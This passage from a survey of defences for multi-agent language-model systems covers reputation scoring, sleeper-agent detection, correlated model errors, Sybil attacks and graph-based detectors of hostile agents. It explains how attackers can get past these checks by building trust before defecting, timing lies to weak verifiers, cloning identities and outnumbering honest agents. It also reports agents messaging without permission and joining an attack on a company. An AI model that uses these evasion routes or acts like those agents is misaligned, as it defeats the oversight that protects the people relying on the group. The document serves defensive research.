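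EscRepVote removes this plateau by raising the penalty with each offense. The first false report counts three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for true reports grows only linearly. The score of any reporter that keeps making false reports at a constant rate therefore eventually falls to zero.

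Ye and Steinhardt also calculate how many false reports an attacker can file without its score ever falling below its initial value. With 300 reports in all, the formulas allow 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the constant threefold penalty, and nine under EscRepVote. The attacker can reach each maximum by filing all its true reports first, so these figures cover an attacker that builds up trust before it defects. The calculation assumes, however, that the checking model is always right.

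Escalation also drives honest agents' scores to zero if they sometimes make mistakes. If one in 20 of an agent's reports is wrong, its score first drops below 2/3 after 120 reports and falls to 0.38 after 400. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. A system that runs for months would have to reduce the penalties for old mistakes, which would give attackers some of their budget back.

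Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents while sparing good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With fine-tuned bad agents on the social network, removing an agent after any report scored 1.33, and checking every report scored 1.89, compared with 2.30 for RepVote and 2.76 for EscRepVote. EscRepVote ranked first or second among five rules in 11 of 12 combinations of market and type of bad agent.

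A harsher rule that removed a reporter after one rejected report did best in five of the 12 settings, all with agents that had been given hints or orders to abuse the system. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot market, it scored 0.72, worse than chance, because it removed good agents for honest mistakes. These scores are noisy, though. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in one setting over eight runs, but 3.40 in the same setting in a follow-up with four runs.

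### DynaTrust and sleeper agents

A sleeper agent behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines an asymmetric Beta score with a check of every instruction one agent sends another. A small auditor model lets clearly harmless instructions through and passes the rest to a jury of other agents with relevant roles and sufficient trust.

Each juror estimates the risk of the instruction and states its confidence. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block, weighted by the juror's trust times its stated confidence. The system then updates the sender's score, counting an unsafe instruction Ψ times as much as a safe one, where Ψ is much greater than 1. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the sender and replaces it with a clean copy.

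The stated confidence is a weak point, as in CP-WBFT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes most jurors are honest and that a coordinated group could get past it.

The DynaTrust experiments used programming tasks in four multi-agent frameworks with five older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary tasks outnumbered attack triggers five to one.

| Defense | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks solved |
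|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

AgentShield, an earlier defense that checks messages without keeping a record of each agent, blocked 48.7% of attacks. Comparing DynaTrust with immediate isolation is more informative about the value of a score. DynaTrust blocked almost as many attacks as immediate isolation and avoided most of the damage isolation does to ordinary work, because it tolerates an occasional mistake.

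Most of DynaTrust's protection came from judging the instructions. When Li and colleagues switched off the evolving trust scores and kept the other components, it still blocked an average of 80% of attacks. Adding the scores raised that by about 12 percentage points and reduced false alarms from 6.6% to just over 2%.

The scoring system was also slow to remove a persistent attacker. In a trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the hostile agent's score dropped sharply after attacks on turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and it didn't fall below the threshold until turn 69. The long-run formula helps explain how this can happen. If an agent attacks in one of every six interactions and the jury catches every attack, the agent's score settles below 0.3 only if Ψ is at least 12.

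The attackers in these tests responded to fixed triggers and did not track their own scores, so the results don't show how long an agent could keep attacking if it paused whenever its score came close to 0.3.

### Limiting permissions instead of votes

Nipu and colleagues use trust to decide what an agent may do, such as calling a tool or changing a file. The system recalculates the agent's trust after every step, and each permission has its own threshold, so an agent can lose a high-risk permission but keep a low-risk one. This suits agents that act on their own, because one harmful action can do damage before any vote takes place.

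The system keeps five scores for each agent instead of one. The lowest layer, epistemic reliability, measures whether the agent's claims are correct. The layers above it cover cooperative behavior, adherence to the agent's role, social accountability and institutional rules. Each score follows the Beta rule, with forgetting and a heavier penalty for failures.

A low score in one layer reduces the scores above it. If an agent has 0.93 for behavior but only 0.4 for epistemic reliability, and the link between the layers has a strength of 0.5, its behavior score counts as

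0.93 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.4)) = 0.65.

The system combines the layers' scores in an average that stays close to the lowest one. With five equally weighted layers and the paper's simulation settings, the combined score can't exceed 1.31 times the lowest score, so an agent can't make up for false claims by being agreeable.

Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation without language models. Up to step 80, the simulated agent passed about 90% of the checks in every layer. It then failed 70% of the epistemic checks while its behavior stayed cooperative. The system withdrew a high-risk permission with a threshold of 0.55 after an average of 3.1 steps.

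That is fast, but the threshold was probably close to the agent's normal score. By their formulas, the epistemic score alone would have taken about ten steps to fall from 0.75 to 0.55. The combined score crossed the threshold much earlier, so a reliable agent could well lose the same permission after a short run of honest mistakes.

The method also assumes that every layer has an informative check. An agent that passes the epistemic checks and lies only where nobody checks would keep its permissions. Even a perfect system of this kind cannot undo what an agent did with its permissions before its score fell.

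### MiniRep step by step

Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep to reduce an agent's influence on the same question on which it defects. The system works with ten agents, up to three of them hostile, and handles each question as follows:

1. It scores the quality of every answer. Three quarters of the score normally come from a verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that estimates whether the answer is right. The rest comes from agreement among the agents, with all agents on the same model counting as one source.
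2. It estimates the risk that an answer is part of an attack. A small neural network looks for signs such as false claims that everyone agrees or text that tries to override instructions. The software blocks up to three suspicious answers, as well as any that it can't read.
3. It takes each agent's weight from earlier questions and multiplies it by exp(3(q − m) − 8r), where q is the quality of the current answer, m the median quality and r the risk. It reduces the weight by a further 99% if it has blocked the answer, and by 98% if it recently had reason to suspect the agent.
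4. It caps the total weight of each clone group, meaning agents that run on the same model and so tend to make the same errors. Three clones with equal weights together get 1.11 times the weight of one.
5. It selects seven of the ten agents, preferring those with the highest weights. Where possible, they come from at least three models, with no more than three agents from any one model. The weighted votes of these seven determine the answer.
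6. Only then does it update the agents' records for the next question.

In the earlier example, three malicious agents give the wrong center for a circle. If each has a historical weight of 1 and each of the seven honest agents has 0.4, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 2.8 on history alone. But if the wrong answer has a quality of 0.3 and a risk of 0.1, while the right one has a quality of 0.7 and negligible risk, each malicious agent's weight drops to exp(−1.2 − 0.8), or 0.14. The right answer then leads by 2.8 to 0.4 before the caps and the selection are applied.

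The update in step 6 uses both forgetting and asymmetry. MiniRep keeps a long-term average of each agent's quality and a recent one. A poor answer moves the recent average 30% of the way toward that answer's quality, but a better answer moves it only 8% of the way. An agent whose recent average is 0.8 drops to 0.62 after one answer of quality 0.2, and eight more answers at 0.8 recover only about half of the loss.

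If the detector flags an answer, the agent's influence is severely limited for the next three questions. The record of suspicion fades faster after three acceptable answers in a row. This lets both honest agents flagged by mistake and attackers that wait regain influence.

### How MiniRep performed

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks each from three datasets, covering competition math (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labeling emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). For each dataset, they combined four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents were hostile, and seven types of attack, which gave 112 attack conditions. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including equal voting, Beta reputation and EigenTrust.

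| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass all tests | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, exactly the right labels | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit (F1) | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

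MiniRep's clearest advantage was on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. But it was 7.5 points ahead without an attack, and its lead under attack was almost the same. MiniRep lost an average of 4.8 points under attack, while Beta reputation lost only 0.9. Attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.9% of the attacked questions under MiniRep, compared with 5.8% under Beta reputation. MiniRep's advantage on MATH therefore seems to come mainly from choosing better answers in general, not from greater resistance to attacks.

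The advantage also depended on having good answers to choose from. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep averaged 35.7% on MATH under attack, and Beta reputation averaged 36.0%.

On code, MiniRep and EigenTrust were nearly tied under attack. One likely reason is that every method also ran the programs on each task's public examples. Passing these examples counted for more than the agents' votes and weights together, so the choice of reputation system had less effect. The choice still mattered, because an attacker can write a program that passes the examples and fails the hidden tests. Equal voting fell from 79.5% to 51.75% under attack.

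On the emotion task, MiniRep did worse than the best other method on the partial-credit measure, with or without an attack. It also used a different rule for combining labels there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reputation.

The eight trust-then-defect tests on programming tasks used seven strong and three weak agents. The three attackers behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks. In four tests, all of them then attacked on every task, and in the other four, only some attacked at a time. MiniRep beat the best other method in five tests, by one to three points, tied in two, and lost one, 79% to 82%.

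When all three attacked, equal voting dropped from 83% to between 45% and 48%. MiniRep solved 81% or 82%, and plain Beta reputation solved 75% to 80%. Beta reputation lowers an attacker's high score only slowly, yet it did better than that would suggest, probably because it counted only the votes of its seven highest-ranked agents. An attacker loses its vote as soon as seven others rank above it, even if its score is still far above 0.5.

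The tests in which only some attackers were active are weaker evidence about the defenses, because equal voting lost only two to five points in them, which left little damage to prevent. The attackers used MiniRep's current scores to choose which of them would attack, but they did not try to write answers that would deceive its verifier.

The verifier provided most of the protection on MATH. It rated 98% of the attackers' wrong answers as poor, along with 45% of all other answers, many of which may have been honest mistakes. The combined detector, which is supposed to identify attacks, flagged only about 35% of the attackers' answers on MATH and 9–10% on code. MiniRep can reject a bad answer without identifying its author as hostile, but it then penalizes the author's record less.

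These results have several limitations. All methods processed the same stored answers, with no debate between agents. Zhang and colleagues report single estimates without testing for statistical significance. The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so a one-point lead in a single condition is a difference of one task. The software could flag at most 30% of the agents, exactly the share that was hostile.

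The caps on clone groups require the operator to know which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues argue that a registry could supply this information, but an attacker could avoid the cap by registering three copies under three model names. The researchers trained the verifier and the detector on five of the seven attack types. MiniRep did about as well on the other two, but both are simple changes to a number or an operation in an honest answer.

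### An ordinary error rate with chosen moments

A score computed only from an agent's right and wrong answers cannot detect an attacker that errs as often as honest agents but chooses when to err. Forgetting old answers and penalizing errors more heavily don't help, because both methods treat the attacker's mistakes the same as honest agents' mistakes.

Suppose G joins four honest agents that are each independently right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. All five have equal votes. If G were also honest and equally accurate, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Now suppose G knows the right answer and can see the other votes before voting. It lies only when the other four are split two against two, which happens on 15% of the questions. The group's accuracy across all questions falls to 82%, so its error rate about triples, from 6% to 18%.

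G is right on 85% of the questions, a better record than any honest agent's. Even with the fivefold penalty, its score settles at 0.52, while the honest agents' scores settle at 0.44. A system that gave more weight to higher scores would increase G's influence.

An operator that compared G's errors with the other agents' might notice that G is wrong only on close votes, but G could get another 5% of its answers wrong on other questions and still match the honest agents. Hiding the votes until everyone has answered, as in Johnson's simulations, removes the information that G needs to time its lies this well. G could still save them for questions where it expects the others to disagree, or where a wrong answer is especially valuable to its owner.

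Checking the current answer can stop such a lie if the check works on the questions G chooses to lie about. MiniRep's verifier rated 98% of the attackers' math answers as poor but only about 30% of their programs, so G would do better to lie only on coding questions.

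## Copies, shared errors and false identities

The earlier figure of 94% for a majority of five agents, each right 80% of the time, holds only if they err independently. If all five run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. One owner can also run several agents under different names, so that the group has fewer real voters than it seems to.

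### Why votes need to be independent

Two agents' votes are independent if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the reliability of a majority vote increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The log-odds rule also assumes independence.

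Byzantine-robust protocols guarantee agreement if at most f agents are faulty, but they do not guarantee that this limit will hold. Designers usually justify their choice of f by assuming that agents seldom fail together. Suppose each of seven agents has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, three or more agents are faulty only 0.4% of the time, so f = 2 is a reasonable choice. If all seven run on one model and a fault in that model affects every copy, all seven are faulty 5% of the time, which exceeds the limit.

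Faulty agents can be the majority. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages without permission in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. No voting defense was in place, so the incident is relevant only to the assumption that faulty agents are a minority.

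### The effective number of votes

The correlation of errors, r, is 0 if two agents err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20% of questions. Both are wrong on 4% of all questions if r = 0, and on 12% if r = 0.5. In the second case, when one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

A group of n agents with an average correlation of r has an effective number of votes of

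n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten agents at r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent agents. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of agents can count as more than 1/r, which is 2.

The formula for the effective number of agents comes from the variance of the share of agents that are right. If n independent agents are each right with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)/n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that a correlation of r between agents multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the size of an independent group with the same variance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula's use in voting to papers by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

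The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate that directly. In their model, every agent's judgment mixes a component that all agents share with one of its own, and the latent correlation ρ is the weight of the shared component. The error rate of an infinitely large majority is then

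Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, it is 14%. An unlimited number of agents therefore removes less than a third of a single agent's 20% error rate. (A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to r = 0.37 here, so the two measures are not interchangeable.)

### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model act almost like a single voter. Li and Hai had 28 models judge claims, math solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. When they ran the same model several times with some randomness, the latent correlation between runs had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote among three such runs was hardly better than one run. For open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6.

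*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies.

Shared errors can undermine majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

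Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of the items, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators chose it, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the models were still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

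*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also tested some newer models and asked each one which of two responses was better. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
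| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from three different companies but had the most correlated errors, making the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still the most accurate in the table, because 1.4 effective votes from very good judges can give a more accurate result than 3.8 from mediocre ones. Adding the second and third models improved on a single model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

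### Whether mixing model families helps

Replacing copies of one model with different models usually lowers the correlation, but choosing those models from different companies does little to lower it further. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

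Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors much more. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest models. On the first dataset, the weak models' extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of mixing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that a model that tends toward the wrong answer can make a group worse, however different its errors are.

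Differences in how models behave seem to matter more than who developed them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge than one from the same family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one worked better. This result comes from only six set-ups.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated such differences without marked answers. They measured how much space a compression program saves by processing two models' texts together, which shows how many patterns the texts share. Among 38 models, the pairs with the most different texts had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak but had the same direction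 on all ten benchmarks.

When possible, a designer should measure how correlated the agents' errors are on questions with known answers and choose agents accordingly. More sophisticated vote weighting is a poor substitute for choosing agents this way. In Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Hossain and colleagues built a program that chooses between majority voting and rules that discount correlated votes, and it chose majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

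Low correlation on test questions also doesn't guarantee that agents will withstand an attacker. An attacker who can choose the question, or plant a document that all the agents will read, can look for a case where they fail together. Yang and colleagues note that shared prompts and sources, like shared models, can correlate agents' behavior.

### Shared error, collusion and Sybil attacks

Suppose three of the seven agents with the concert tickets answer 456. The vote looks the same in all of the following cases.

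| Cause | Who is behind the three votes | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Three owners whose agents run on the same model and misread the discount | No |
| Collusion | Three owners who have agreed to push 456 | Yes |
| Sybil attack | One owner who has registered three agents | Yes |

A fault bound of f covers collusion among up to f Byzantine agents. Shared errors can affect more than f agents even if every agent follows the protocol. In a Sybil attack, the attacker chooses how many votes it has, so a bound on the number of agents doesn't limit its votes.

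*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "Sybil attack" more broadly, to include cases where one agent compromises others to act for it. Identity checks are little help against this because the compromised agents and their owners are genuine. The same report describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. Many of these agents may have been harmless, but one vote per agent would have given some people far more influence than others.

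Reputation gives limited protection against large numbers of false identities. In Johnson's protocol, every new identity starts with the minimum weight, but an attacker can create thousands of them at almost no cost. If ten established agents have a weight of 0.9 each and newcomers have 0.1 each, 91 newcomers can outvote all ten. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they gain influence, but an attacker can wait. False identities can also distort the reputation scores. In simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), pooled ratings were reliable only while most raters were honest.

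### Douceur's result

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A participant in a network sees other parties only through their messages. It can test a new identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

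A direct test of whether identities belong to different parties must require a task that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard computational puzzle within a minute. A party with five times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still solve five puzzles and pass as five participants. The tests must also take place simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same computer and create as many identities as it likes.

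Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, three hostile parties can vouch for an unlimited number of false names. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even one weak attacker can present a different name to each group of three, so 30 honest participants would provide enough vouchers for ten false names.

Douceur also calculates how false identities lower a fault bound. If a system can withstand faults in a fraction φ of its identities, and each attacker can present g identities, the system can withstand attacks from only a fraction φ/g of the parties. With a bound of one third and five identities per attacker, that fraction is one in fifteen. For example, nine honest agents can withstand one attacker with four identities, because the total is 13 = 3 × 4 + 1, but not one with five.

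Requiring an expensive resource limits false identities but doesn't rule them out. For language-model agents, a puzzle that takes a lot of computation would mostly measure how much the agents' owner can spend.

### Registries and deposits

A registry can act as the central authority. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to an owner with a verified legal identity. This makes a false name harder to obtain and the owner accountable. But a verified owner can still register many agents, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid identities among the threats to such systems. The registry therefore has to limit votes per owner, and even then an attacker can set up several companies. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring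 that each party gets only one identity. The group also has to trust whoever runs the registry.

Another option is to charge for every identity. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that attackers often pay less than the intended price because one resource can support several identities. If a resource costs K and supports m identities, and each identity costs a further c, then g identities cost

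K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc

instead of g(K + c), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose registration requires a phone number that costs $1 and works for five accounts, plus a fee of 10 cents per account. Ten accounts should cost $11, but the attacker needs only two numbers and pays $3. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates per account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

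Raising the price of the phone number can hurt honest users more than attackers. If it rises from $1 to $2, an honest user with one account pays a dollar more, while the attacker pays only 20 cents more per account. Keeping the original price but limiting each number to one account restores the attacker's full cost of $11 per account and costs the honest user nothing extra. The same applies to agents if one server or paid account with a model provider can support many of them.

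Deposits avoid the problem if voting weight depends on the amount deposited instead of the number of names. A hundred agents with $1 each then have the same weight together as one agent with $100. However, the rule favors wealthy owners. If honest agents have deposited $9,000 in total, an attacker needs $4,500 to hold a third of the weight and break the fault bound. The attacker may get the money back unless someone can prove misconduct and confiscate the deposit.

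### Ten honest users of one good model

A group can also cap the total weight of agents that run on one model or come from one provider, as Zhang and colleagues do in MiniRep. Such caps limit shared errors and lazy Sybil attacks, but they can be unfair to honest users. Suppose ten separate owners choose the same model, which is right 90% of the time, and three others choose different models that are right 70% of the time. As an extreme case, assume that the ten copies always give the same answer, while different models err independently. The table shows how often the group of 13 is right on questions with two possible answers, if a coin flip decides ties.

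| Rule | Share of weight held by the ten | Right normally | Right when the shared model is faulty and always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | 77% | 90% | 0% |
| One vote per model | 25% | 85% | 56% |
| One log-odds weight per model | 46% | 91% | 34% |

Giving each model one vote makes the group less accurate than the good model alone, because a model that is right 90% of the time counts the same as one that is right 70% of the time. Weighting each model by its log-odds of being right fixes this, with all copies of the good model sharing a single weight. The ten owners of those copies together still have less weight than the other three owners, but the extra copies added no evidence. Under this rule, limiting the copies to one weight does not reduce the group's accuracy, and it gives the group some protection if the shared model fails.

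The cap is harder to defend when the ten agents are not true copies. Their owners may have given them different documents or tools, which can make their errors less alike. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the ten agents count as 3.6 votes, and a cap of one would discard most of their evidence. It is therefore better to base the cap on the measured correlation than on the model's name. If the agents are voting on how to spend a shared budget, each vote expresses an owner's wishes rather than an estimate of a fact, so ten owners have a claim to ten votes whatever model they use.

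A cap of one vote per model also gives owners a reason to pick worse models. An owner that shares the good model has a tenth of a vote but would get a full vote by switching to a 70%-accurate model that nobody else uses. An attacker can get several full votes this way by using several cheap models.

A group can limit each owner's total voting weight to address false identities, and discount agents whose errors are measurably correlated to address shared errors. Using separate limits is fairer to honest owners, who then lose weight under the discount only to the extent that their agents repeat each other's mistakes. Neither limit stops owners who run different models and behave normally until they agree to lie together.

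## Isolating suspect agents

Limits on weight apply to every owner or model, suspected or not. A group can also act against an individual agent it considers hostile or faulty. The milder measures are easy to reverse, which matters because many suspects turn out to be honest.

### Four grades of isolation

| Measure | Effect | How to undo it | Cost if the agent was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower its weight | Its answers count for less | Raise the weight again | The group loses part of the evidence in its votes |
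| Ignore one message | The group discards one answer and accepts the next | The next answer counts again, but a decision made without the message may stand | One lost answer |
| Cut its links | Other agents stop receiving its messages | Restore the links | The others can't learn from it while the cut lasts |
| Expel it | It loses its vote and its place in the group | Readmit it, without the work it missed | All its later answers, and a smaller group |

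Expelling agents can also reduce the group's fault tolerance. Seven agents can withstand two Byzantine members. If two are hostile and the group expels one of them, six agents remain with one hostile member, which they can withstand. If it expels an honest agent instead, six remain with two hostile members, one more than they can withstand. If decisions require five matching votes, the original group of seven also can't decide anything after losing three agents. Lowering the quorum to fit the smaller group would let it decide again, but safety would then depend on having removed the right agents.

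None of these measures reverses what an agent has already done. Yang and colleagues note that prevention works only if a defense acts before the harm becomes irreversible, and they call recovery a key challenge. Li and colleagues criticize defenses that block agents permanently with no way to regain trust, so DynaTrust replaces a suspect agent with a clean copy.

### Detectors that read the message graph

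To isolate an agent, the group first has to identify it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat the group as a graph in which each agent is a node and each communication link is an edge. After every round, their system works as follows:

1. It turns each agent's answers so far into an embedding, and does the same for the messages sent over each link.
2. A graph neural network, which combines the numbers for each node with those for its neighbors and links, estimates the probability that the agent is under attack.
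3. The software cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents for the next round.

A flagged agent still receives messages, so an honest but misled agent can read corrections. A hostile agent can also keep reading what the others write.

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations among GPT-4o mini agents that included labeled attackers. The attackers had harmful instructions or false memories, or they misused tools. The main measure was the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output, so it also counted honest mistakes. In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, this share rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds without a defense, but only to 29% with G-Safeguard. However, G-Safeguard made tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents worse in all four types of network. In the star, for example, it raised the share from 17% to 25%.

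G-Safeguard transferred well to larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the share of bad output in a group of 65 from 51% to 12%. It transferred much less well to new kinds of attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *BlindGuard* by training it on harmful instructions and testing it on false memories.

The BlindGuard detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns from normal conversations and from artificial anomalies, created by adding random noise to some agents' embeddings. It then scores each agent by how much its embedding differs from the other agents' and cuts the highest-scoring agents' incoming and outgoing links.

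*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison of individual words. Its detector, XG-Guard, measures how far each agent's text and words lie from the group's average, and it can show which words raised the score. It highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate", but it sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its defense with all three detectors.

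The table compares them on false-memory attacks. AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection. The last two columns are estimates that assume groups of eight agents and an AUC calculated from the final flags. The published values fit both assumptions.

| Detector | AUC | Attackers found | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on this type of attack | 94–96% | 92–96% | 3–5% |
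| G-Safeguard, trained on another type | 60–64% | 49–55% | 27–30% |
| BlindGuard | 73–79% | 67–73% | 16–20% |
| XG-Guard | 91–96% | 88–95% | 3–7% |

These tests were easier than real use, where the number of attackers is unknown. Miao and colleagues always planted three attackers and flagged the three agents with the highest scores, and Pan and colleagues also flagged three. That rule would flag at least two honest agents in a group with one attacker, and three in a group with none. *PropGuard* (2026) also criticizes such detectors for depending on a particular task or network, which limits their transfer to new ones.

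### Agents that attackers have misled

Cutting off attackers may come too late if they have already persuaded other agents. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an honest agent "infected" if an attack changed its initially right answer to a wrong one. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for false memories and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defense acted only against the original attackers than when it also treated infected agents.

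INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including its model, role and memory. It leaves infected agents in place but uses a language model to remove malicious content from their replies. When GPT-4o mini agents faced tool attacks, 68% of output was bad without a defense, 13% with G-Safeguard and 2% with INFA-Guard.

Replacing a suspect agent with a copy of another agent keeps the group the same size, but the copy's vote adds little evidence. If the software replaces three agents in a group of seven with copies of agent A, four of the seven votes together provide little more evidence than A's vote alone.

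In the same comparison, a defense that expels suspects raised the share of bad output on school math problems from 18% with no defense to 36%. A milder version that tried to redirect suspects instead raised it to 27%, so part of the problem was probably how the defense chose its suspects.

### When the outlier is right

BlindGuard and XG-Guard both assume that the agent that differs most from the group is the attacker. Pan and colleagues state that this requires most agents to be benign, so that the group's average represents normal behavior. G-Safeguard avoids this assumption by learning from labeled attackers, but this requires examples of the attack.

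BlindGuard's anomaly score for agent i in a group of N is

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(z(i), z(j)),

where z(i) is the agent's processed embedding, sim measures similarity, and the sum runs over all agents j. An agent with a low average similarity gets a high anomaly score. As a simplification, let the similarity be 1 for two agents that give the same ticket total and 0 for two that don't. If the software flags three of the seven agents, the result depends on how many honest agents misread the discount:

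- In the original vote, the four agents that answer 476 have an average similarity of 4/7 and the three that answer 456 have 3/7. The software flags E, F and G. The right answer wins, but two of the three flagged agents are honest.
- If D also misreads the discount, the averages are reversed. The software flags A, B and C, the only agents with the right answer, and the hostile agent stays.
- If A alone answers 476, its average is 1/7 and everyone else's is 6/7. A is now the clearest outlier in the group.

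A correct agent therefore looks more suspicious the fewer agents agree with it. Correct agents are often in the minority when models share errors. In the test on Colombian law, dissenters had the right answer on about one question in seven.

Attackers that form a majority benefit in the same way. If five of eight agents send the same false answer and the three honest ones agree on the right answer, the method flags exactly those three. A minority of attackers can also succeed if the honest agents disagree with one another. Suppose three attackers send the same answer and five honest agents each give a different one. Each attacker has an average similarity of 3/8, and each honest agent has 1/8. The outlier premise therefore requires honest agents to resemble one another more than the attackers do. Tests by Xu and colleagues showed that this is hard to ensure for free text.

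Real embeddings contain more than an agent's final answer, so a detector may flag an attacker whose wording is manipulative without flagging a dissenter that argues normally. This advantage disappears if attackers learn to imitate normal messages.

### One hostile agent in twenty

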